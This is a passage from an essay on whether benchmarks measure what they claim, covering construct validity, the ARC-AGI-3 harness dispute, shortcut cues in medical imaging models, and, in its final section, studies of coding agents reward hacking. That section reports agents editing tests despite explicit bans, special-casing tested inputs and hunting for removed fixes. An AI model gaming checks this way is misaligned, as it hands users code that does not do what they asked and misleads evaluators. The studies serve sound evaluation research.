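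The comparison is harder to interpret for AI systems than for people. Models trained with more computing power tend to improve on most tests at once, so a high correlation between tests of different abilities could come from a shared method or from a general ability.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of two standard threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test covers too little of the ability, and construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the ability affects the score. MNLI had both problems, since it contained very few pairs on which the word-overlap rule fails, and a model could raise its score by using words like "nobody" as cues.

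### Benchmarks for general abilities

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that machine learning researchers have let a few datasets define broad abilities. The title refers to a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. Their main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, half of which are inference tasks.

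They do not object to benchmarks for concrete tasks. Shared tests became common in the 1980s in speech recognition and machine translation, where researchers could check whether the test resembled the practical task. A benchmark for "general language understanding" has no such task to be compared with, so its makers need some other basis for deciding what to include.

According to Raji and colleagues, those reasons were mostly matters of convenience. The makers of GLUE collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, an English word database that other researchers had built for another purpose. In one version of ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Yet Microsoft called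 it an important milestone toward general AI when one of its models beat the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021.

Raji and colleagues think that expanding these benchmarks would still leave them incomplete. They recommend benchmarks with a narrow, stated purpose, along with other methods such as error analysis and systematic test suites.

The argument about how the tasks were chosen is convincing, but the claim that no dataset can measure a general ability seems too strong. Every test, including a driving test, is finite, yet people still draw reasonable conclusions from a good sample of situations. GLUE's makers had no reason to think their tasks were a good sample of language understanding.

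Schlangen addresses the same gap. A dataset may represent a task badly, as in the example where every sentence about giraffes is true. Showing that the task requires the intended capability takes a separate argument, which papers that introduce a dataset usually leave implicit. Even after completely repairing the giraffe dataset, someone would still have to show that judging sentences against pictures takes understanding.

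Samuel Bowman, who led the work on SNLI, and George Dahl argued in 2021 that a good language benchmark should have reliable labels, include enough examples to detect real differences between systems, and not reward socially biased systems. Above all, it should be valid, meaning that a good score implies robust performance on the task. But in a passage that Raji and colleagues quote, they write that they "know of no simple test" for validity.

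Also in 2021, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied the psychologists' framework to computer systems in general. They point out that inferring something unobservable from data, such as a teacher's effectiveness from pupils' test results, relies on a measurement model, a set of assumptions linking the data to the construct. Harm can result when those assumptions are wrong.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws on later work by Wallach and others that starts from a "background concept", meaning everything different people mean by a word. Researchers then choose one explicit definition, design a procedure to measure it, and obtain scores. This sequence makes it easier to say where a benchmark went wrong. The definition may leave out part of what people meant, or the procedure may not fit the definition.

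### What benchmark makers report

Most benchmarks for language models leave a gap somewhere in this sequence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started with 46,114 papers that six leading conferences published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out most of the unsuitable ones. From the remaining 522, a team of 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each:

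| What the paper does | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Gives some evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Uses error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The experts judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. About 59% of all the benchmarks therefore had either a disputed definition or none.

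These figures describe what papers report, so a benchmark without any stated evidence may still be valid. The standard for evidence was also low, since it included authors' suggestions that their design captured what users want. Two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Missing evidence of validity isn't evidence that a test is invalid, so *The Benchmark Trap* is wrong to conclude from this review and earlier criticism that many benchmarks are "largely useless". But the review does give the operationalist some support, because over half of these benchmarks had no agreed standard apart from the test, which makes it difficult to say that a model with a high score fell short of one.

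Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, generally valid as a measure of how well models solve such problems. Its makers also describe it as useful for probing reasoning, but that broader claim needs more support than the scores provide. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because they had seen some of the originals in training.

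Tests designed for people can cause a related problem. The AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on it and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues suggest that where nobody agrees on a definition of a capability, benchmark makers can at least state what does not count, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. This would rule out some shortcuts in advance without requiring a complete definition.

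Researchers have since begun to use benchmark scores to check validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) looks for convergent and discriminant validity in 56 benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, using models' scores on individual items. Developers often don't publish these item-level scores, so *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls on them to release the data.

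### ARC-AGI-3 and the test setup

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, does start from an explicit definition. Its makers, the ARC Prize Foundation, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. They explain in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) how they turned this into a score. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to find out what the available actions do and what counts as winning. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the system needs $a$, its score for that level, up to a cap, is

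$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%.

Someone could accept the definition and still build a different test. This one counts actions but not computing time. Without the squaring, the same performance would earn 50%. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

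When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. The foundation had decided not to use a special harness, the software that controls a model's tools and its memory of earlier moves. Its researchers had found that a harness built with knowledge of a few games raised one model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Such a harness contains some of its designers' understanding of the games, so a score achieved with it partly measures that understanding.

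But any test of a model needs software to run it. OpenAI found that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. The model could see only the moves still on record and some brief notes. OpenAI switched on two general settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of dropping it.

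Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went much further. Their harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. They also reran games that had gone badly with more reasoning, and kept the better score. Here is how one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did on the public games:

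| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Official software | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

In response, François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but considers general settings available to all customers fair if testers report the settings and the cost (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

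ARC Prize now publishes results for two setups. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other, called the provider adapter, also preserves hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for that model on games that are not public. In November 2026, its successor became the first model to reach 100%, as ARC Prize's *Results* page records. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that this was with the adapter, and gives the standard score as well:

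| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Since each model plays the same games in both columns, the standard score must partly measure how well a model writes notes to itself. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, but above 96% at every setting with the adapter.

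Most of the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% to 99.9% must have come from the model, because Sol had much the same settings and played the easier public games. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore only half right.

ARC Prize says its two setups serve different purposes. The standard harness compares all models under the same minimal conditions, in which the foundation believes a future AGI should succeed. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers had no scratch pad but could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

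A strict operationalist would say that the setups define two abilities, and that GPT-6.2 Astra has all of one and 70.3% of the other. This view is consistent, but it leaves no way to ask which setup better measures intelligence. ARC Prize, OpenAI and Chollet were all arguing about that question, and they could do so because they had some idea of what the test was for.

### Moving the goalposts

Critics who revise a test after a machine passes it are often accused of moving the goalposts, and ARC Prize is an obvious target. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC test, and 87.5% with far more computing power. ARC Prize announced these results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and said that a second test would follow that was easy for people and harder for AI. A fourth is now in development, and Faisal reports that it will test whether systems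 can create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

The foundation defends its approach by saying it wants to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which *ARC-AGI-3* openly calls "definitionally a moving target". No single test in the series can therefore show that a system has AGI, because the series ends only when nobody can think of a skill that people still learn more efficiently than AI.

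Researchers can revise a benchmark by changing the definition of the capability or the procedure for measuring it. If they keep the definition but change the procedure because it rewards something the definition excludes, they are correcting a bad measure and may have to reinterpret old scores. If they change the definition, they have changed what the benchmark is meant to measure, and the old result should stand because the system did what the old definition required.

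ARC-AGI-3 involved both. The foundation had designed its first two tests so that memorised patterns would not help, but came to believe that models had trained on many similar puzzles. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3, which used the tests' number code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. This shows that the model knew the format, but not that it solved the puzzles from memory. If the foundation is right, making the new private games unlike the public ones corrects a fault in the measure. But ARC-AGI-3 also requires players to explore and to work out their own goals, which the earlier tests did not. Those requirements are a new target, so failing to meet them does not mean that a model has failed the earlier tests.

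The adapter also changed the procedure, and it raised scores, so revisions don't always favour the sceptics. ARC Prize also accepted a result that contradicted its own prediction. It had expected AI to need more actions than people even after learning to solve the games, but GPT-6 Astra used fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize writes that the model "clears this bar" but does not call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It had already said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

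Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, likewise calls the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and says the key question is how robust the ability is. That question is reasonable, but it would be a better challenge with a test and a score that would settle it, since otherwise a critic can repeat it after every success.

The complaint about SNLI was a correction by this standard. The task had always been described as judging a hypothesis against a premise, and fastText scored far above chance without seeing any premises. Critics didn't have to redefine inference to conclude that much of this score measured something other than inference.

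HANS is a less clear case. Its sentence pairs fit the original description of the task, so BERT's mistakes on them are inference errors. But HANS both corrected the overlap problem and required harder grammar than MNLI. We can't tell from BERT's score alone how much of the drop came from each change, which is why McCoy and colleagues' comparison with people matters.

Whether an adversarial example shows a model failure or a flaw in the task definition depends on what was claimed for the model. If developers promised only accurate labels for ordinary photographs, resistance to invisible changes is a new requirement. But if they said that the model recognises objects as people do, their claim already included that resistance, because a person still sees the panda in a photograph after such a change.

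## How the purpose of a prediction decides which cues are acceptable

The claims developers make for a model affect which cues it may use. In medicine, one prediction can serve several purposes. An estimate of a patient's risk of death could help an insurer forecast its costs or help a doctor decide whether to send the patient home, and a cue that is sound for the first purpose may be dangerous for the second.

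### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems and tested them on a third. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the 42,396 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, but only 1.2% of the 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% of the 3,807 from Indiana.

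They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai test | NIH test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
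| Nothing (ranks patients by hospital alone) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.5 |

The classifier trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from them, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The last row explains most of the difference. If we pick one patient with pneumonia and one without from the pooled test, roughly 74% of the time the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A rule that ranks Mount Sinai patients higher gets these pairs right without using the X-rays. It is wrong in about 2% of pairs and has to guess in the remaining quarter, where both patients come from the same hospital.

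The published figures imply that the classifier was right on about 98% of the pairs that mixed the two hospitals. Always choosing the Mount Sinai patient would have done equally well. Only comparisons within a single hospital show how well the classifier reads lungs. It scored 0.805 and 0.733 on those, and its Indiana score is no lower than either. The 0.931 was therefore a misleading measure of how well the classifier detects pneumonia, even at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

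To test whether classifiers exploit differences in disease rates, Zech and colleagues also made five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, and only the split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
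| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the rates diverged, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. This is strong evidence that the classifiers used the hospital as a cue. It also suggests that this made them worse at reading lungs, although the Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

Technicians place a small metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and this token is one sign of which hospital an X-ray came from. The evidence that a network learned to detect it comes from one that Zech and colleagues trained to name the hospital, which was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Bell and Wang attribute this to the pneumonia classifier, which was a separate network. The pneumonia classifier may have used the token too, but it had many other cues available.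 The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Each region's value also depends on neighbouring parts of the image, which weakens this evidence, but cropping out the token would probably not have hidden the hospital.

### What a disease rate is good for

A hospital's disease rate helps predict whether a patient there has the disease. Suppose a certain shadow on the lung is five times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, a patient with the shadow has about a 72% chance of having pneumonia. At the NIH's rate of 1.2%, the chance is about 6%. An estimate that ignored the hospital would be badly wrong for patients in at least one of the two.

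But the hospital's pneumonia rate doesn't help a doctor decide which of two Mount Sinai patients is ill. At a new hospital it can mislead, because X-rays that happen to look like Mount Sinai's would get high scores even if pneumonia is rare there.

Part of the difference in rates may have come from labeling rather than disease. Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other hospitals used. Information about the hospital was therefore useful for predicting the labels.

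Keeping to one hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Within Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could distinguish their X-rays without error.

Adding training data from a second hospital can make a model less accurate for some patients. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained models on four collections of chest X-rays, singly and in pairs. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without a disease at each of two hospitals, and took the lowest of the four results. In 47 of 108 comparisons, this figure was lower for a model trained on both hospitals than for a model trained on one, even though the test covered both. In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose in the groups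 whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from the hospital alone and fell in the others.

### When treatment hides the risk

The hospital cue fails when the model is used elsewhere, but a cue can also be reliable everywhere and still be wrong for the decision at hand. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the systems learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

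In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment more than offset the added risk. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. A hospital that used the model's predictions to decide whom to admit would have sent them home without the treatment that had made their risk look low.

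The model had learned the answer to a different question from the one the doctors were asking:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient, usual care}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient, sent home})$$

Suppose 30% of patients with asthma would die if sent home, but only 5% die in intensive care. If all of them receive intensive care, the records show only the 5% death rate, so even a perfect model of the records would predict a low risk. Tests on new patients, or at another hospital that treats asthma the same way, would confirm that prediction. The fault here is clearly in the task definition, because the label recorded what happened after treatment, while doctors needed to know the risk without intensive care to decide who should receive it.

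The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers still chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see and correct it, whereas the networks might have contained similar patterns that nobody would notice. This worry was reasonable, because Caruana and colleagues used a newer method that shows the effect of each factor and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason.

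None of these patterns is a mistake for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get. Asthma does predict that. In *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the original model is correct for actuarial use but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

Treatment can also leave visible traces. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier could learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. Such a classifier might work at every hospital that uses drains. It could help researchers count past cases in an archive, but in an emergency department it could miss patients who don't have a drain yet.

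A related problem occurs in cancer research, where some models predict from a microscope image of a tumour whether it has a particular mutation. Such predictions could replace a laboratory test. Dawood, Branson and colleagues found in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026) that the models' accuracy varied substantially with the tumour's other characteristics. For example, mutations in the BRAF gene often occur with a kind of genetic instability, so a model may detect the instability instead of the mutation.

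That may be good enough for choosing which samples to test first, but not for choosing one patient's drug, because the model fails when the mutation and the instability don't occur together. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* reports that the researchers accept such tools for research and triage but not as replacements for molecular tests. It also reports only a modest gain in accuracy on some tasks, from about 75% for predictions based on the tumour's grade alone, which pathologists already assess, to just over 80% for the models.

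### Age, sex and race

Demographic cues are harder to judge because they can be medically relevant and still lead to unfair treatment. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. It matched or outperformed radiologists on three findings, but the share of cases it missed varied more between patient groups than theirs did. In a large collection of X-rays from Boston, it was more likely to wrongly call patients healthy if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40.

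The model's internal representation also contained demographic information that people can hardly see. A simple classifier could use it to identify Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while three radiologists identified race only slightly better than chance. This doesn't prove that the model used race in its diagnoses, but *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that models for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans exploit sex and race, even when the cues are not visually interpretable.

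Some of the gap between age groups could come from the model using disease rates accurately. If young people are ill less often, a model that takes this into account will give them lower scores, and a fixed cutoff will then miss a larger share of those who are ill.

In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) tried to determine why models rely on such cues by removing information about age and sex from the internal representations of six models and retraining a simple disease classifier on what was left. Performance fell in all 12 combinations of model and task. One explanation is that the classifier had used age and sex as cues, for example by treating older-looking eyes as more likely to have glaucoma. Another is that glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, so removing signs of age also removes signs of disease.

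To separate these explanations, Sharma paired each patient with a healthy person of similar age and, where there were enough pairs, the same sex. Age and sex then no longer predicted the diagnosis, so if removing information about them still hurt performance, the cause had to be overlapping biology. On one set of eye photographs, removing this information had lowered AUC by as much as 0.09, but after matching, the drop was no longer detectable. None of the 12 combinations had a remaining drop above 0.005, the smallest that Sharma's test could reliably detect. He therefore attributes all the original drops to shortcuts, although that set of eye photographs had only 79 pairs, so the test could have missed a small biological overlap there.

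His strict definition of a shortcut covers any use of age that works only because age predicts the disease in the sample. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, so a doctor estimating whether someone has it would take age into account. A model could properly do the same if the link between age and glaucoma were the same among its future patients as in the sample. The link was probably different in the set with 79 pairs, because its healthy people were younger than its patients.

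If the model is supposed to report whether the optic disc looks damaged, age is the wrong cue even when it makes the score more accurate. A doctor who combines the model's score with the patient's age would be counting age twice. Ordinary accuracy tests don't detect this reliance on age. When Sharma trained one model further on the same photographs, its AUC did not change, but its glaucoma score tracked age in healthy eyes almost twice as strongly.

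### Four standards for the same cue

Researchers call cues spurious for different reasons. Bell and Wang sorted 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts by the reasons given. They found four standards by reading 65 of the papers closely, and the same four covered the other 222. A paper could use more than one. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on a causal definition, the usual meaning of "spurious" in statistics.

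The table applies the four standards to two of the X-ray cues:

| A model should use only correlations that... | Papers | Hospital as a sign of pneumonia | Chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold on unseen data (generalizability) | 126 (44%) | acceptable for new patients at the same hospitals, spurious in Indiana | acceptable wherever doctors use drains |
| are relevant to the task (relevance) | 104 (36%) | spurious for finding signs in the lungs, acceptable for estimating a patient's risk | spurious for finding the collapse itself, acceptable for counting past cases |
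| are not socially or ethically harmful (harmfulness) | 80 (28%) | spurious if patients at low-rate hospitals go untreated | spurious in an emergency department, acceptable in an archive |
| a person would use (human-likeness) | 53 (18%) | acceptable as background knowledge, spurious if read from faint traces in the image | acceptable, since a radiologist can see the drain |

The chest drain is the clearest example of the disagreement. It meets both the most popular standard and the human-likeness standard, but a classifier that relied on it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis. Testing at more hospitals might not reveal this problem, although it is the obvious remedy for the pneumonia classifier.

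Which cues count as relevant depends on the labels a dataset includes. Bell and Wang give the example of an ImageNet photograph of a person holding up a fish. Its label is "tench", and only the fish counts as relevant because the dataset has no label for "angler". Human-likeness is an odd requirement for systems that are supposed to outperform doctors, because it would rule out any useful sign of disease that doctors can't see.

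A correlation can also be real but harmful to use. Minority groups are the target of much online abuse, so a mention of such a group helps predict that a post is abusive. But a filter that relies on such mentions will also remove harmless posts in which members of these groups describe themselves.

### Once the use is fixed

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what developers or users intend or expect.

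Caruana also thinks that a model's correctness depends on how people will use it, but that view supports a less subjective conclusion. The purpose determines which question to ask about a cue, and the answer is then a matter of fact. Once doctors decide to use a model to choose whom to send home, the risk to patients with asthma at home does not depend on what anyone expects, and the doctors could be wrong about it. Likewise, nobody's intentions affect how well a classifier trained on lopsided data ranks patients in Indiana.

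This reply seems right for generalizability and for most of what people mean by relevance. It also explains why the standards appear to conflict, since most of the disagreements in the table disappear once someone specifies the hospital, the patients and the decision the score will inform. Developers often leave these open. A developer who defines the task as "detect pneumonia" hasn't specified whether the model should look for signs in the lungs or estimate the patient's overall risk, and the hospital is a legitimate cue only for estimating overall risk.

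But facts alone can't settle whether a harm is acceptable. Suppose using age makes a screening tool more accurate overall but causes it to miss more of the young people who are ill. People could agree on what the tool is for and how often it errs, both overall and among young people who are ill, and still disagree about whether it should use age.

The relevant facts can also be hard to establish. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) proposes measuring how well each recorded attribute predicts the label and how easily a model could detect it. This is a good way to find possible shortcuts before training, but age could score highly on both measures whether or not its use is legitimate. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) combines 13 methods for finding shortcuts in a trained model because none is reliable in every case. In tests on data without shortcuts, three of the methods reported one every time.

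In the asthma case, the most direct evidence would come from sending a random half of the patients home, which would be unethical. The researchers could not have corrected the model using the data, so they had to rely on what doctors already knew about asthma.

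## When the instructions state the intent and the system still takes the shortcut

The pneumonia classifiers received X-rays and labels, which did not show what doctors wanted the predictions for. Language models usually get their tasks in words. Someone who asks a coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs) to fix a bug can also tell it not to touch the tests, and can ask afterwards whether it complied. The agent then has information that the earlier systems lacked, and that lack excused many of their shortcuts.

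Agents still take shortcuts when their instructions state the intent, and researchers usually call this reward hacking. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding tasks, the grader is usually a set of tests that run the finished program. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) uses the term broadly enough to include the pneumonia classifiers that learned to recognise hospitals. In both cases, a score stood in for a goal that was harder to measure, but the classifiers had no instructions to judge only by the lungs.

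### Tests that contradict the instructions

When a program passes its tests, it can be hard to tell whether the agent did the task or exploited the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this doubt by altering tests so that they contradict the written task. One task asks for a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, two multiples of 3 qualify (12 and 18), but the altered test expects three. A program can pass only by violating the description, so the pass rate measures how often the agent cheats.

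ImpossibleBench altered the tests for 103 short programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of bugs in real software projects, so that passing them meant violating the written instructions. When the change affected only one expected result, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems but 76% of the SWE-bench tasks. Some agents edited the tests despite an explicit ban, and others wrote code that handled the tested inputs as special cases.

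The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated on LiveCodeBench. The loosest prompt included instructions to follow the specification and to "pass all tests". It was impossible to do both, so a model that passed the tests was still following one of its instructions. Another prompt left out the request to pass the tests, yet GPT-5 and an earlier OpenAI model, o3, still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt, which included an instruction to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification, reduced GPT-5's cheating rate to 1% and o3's to 33%. On SWE-bench, a similarly strict prompt only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

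The SWE-bench agents also had a practical reason to continue. They had been told to stop at a faulty test, but the software kept reporting failures and was designed for them to use up a fixed number of turns. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the problem for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. For the OpenAI models, much of the cheating seems to have happened because they were told to stop but had no good way to do so.

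### How much a stated rule helps

In June 2025, the evaluation organisation METR compared five versions of a prompt, and Rogero reproduces the results. The original prompt led to reward hacking 80% of the time, and adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended, and 70% when a longer appeal said that the work would help Alzheimer's research. All the figures are multiples of five, so they may come from as few as 20 runs per prompt, and the differences could be chance. Even so, none of the wordings came close to stopping the behaviour. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found something similar in separate scenarios, where o3 hacked by far the most, often after instructions not to.

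In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) put the shortcut in the data instead of the tests. They asked seven agents to build models that predict a number or a class from a table. In one task, each row belonged to a source, such as a device or a user, and the number to predict included a fixed offset for that source. The same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could do well by averaging each source's past values. A hidden test used new sources, for which those averages were useless.

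With the basic prompt, judges classified 60.2% of runs across all the tasks as reward hacking. That figure is hard to interpret because the only goal given in the prompt was to get the lowest error. If the predictions were for the same devices, using their past values would be sensible, much as a hospital's disease rate helps predict disease in its new patients. Only the hidden test showed that the designers meant new devices.

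The other prompt did state the intent. It warned against several kinds of shortcut, including this one, and the average rate fell only to 54.0%. This is better evidence of a failure to follow instructions, although the agents differed a lot. The table compares it with results from ImpossibleBench and from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview:

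| Test | Model | Looser or no warning | Stricter warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench with contradictory tests (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| SWE-bench with contradictory tests (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Shortcuts in data (Prasad and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Impossible coding problems (*Reward Hacking*) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
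| | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen (*Reward Hacking*) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The tests differ too much for their rates to be compared, but the effect of a warning clearly varies, from nearly eliminating the behaviour to not reducing it at all, even in models that can read and repeat the rule. Mythos Preview hacked less than Opus 4.6 and responded more to the warning, so newer models are not always worse.

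### Newer measurements

METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard software. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate for Sol depended on how METR treated the exploits:

| Treatment of exploits | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
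|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, so whether the test measures what it is meant to measure depends heavily on what counts as doing the task. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

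Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested nine newer models in November on 20 hard tasks from large software projects. A later version of each project contained a fix for the task, but Gui had removed the later versions and blocked internet access. Eight of the models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, still searched for the fix, first in the project's records and then sometimes across the whole machine. The ninth, Claude Opus 4.8, did nothing that Gui counts as cheating.

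Gui's conclusion that recent Claude models no longer have the problem seems premature. In June, according to Rogero, the software company Cursor had another model review 731 runs of Opus 4.8 on a harder version of SWE-bench. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Perhaps Opus 4.8 uses an answer that is readily available but doesn't search hard when one is missing.

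It is also less clear that these agents violated anyone's instructions. Gui's prompt cast the model as a coding agent and encouraged it to use its tools, and the description of the prompt includes no ban on looking for an existing fix. An engineer who found the official fix for a bug would usually be right to use it. Copying it is a problem here because the test is meant to measure whether the agent can work out the fix itself. In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, the exploit gives the user a program that doesn't do what they asked for.

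### Whether the agent knows

Because agents write out much of their reasoning, researchers can look for signs that an agent recognised the shortcut. Prasad and colleagues had a language model read the runs that both of their judges had classified as reward hacking. For six of the seven agents, it found some awareness in between 88.4% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 100% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of these runs.

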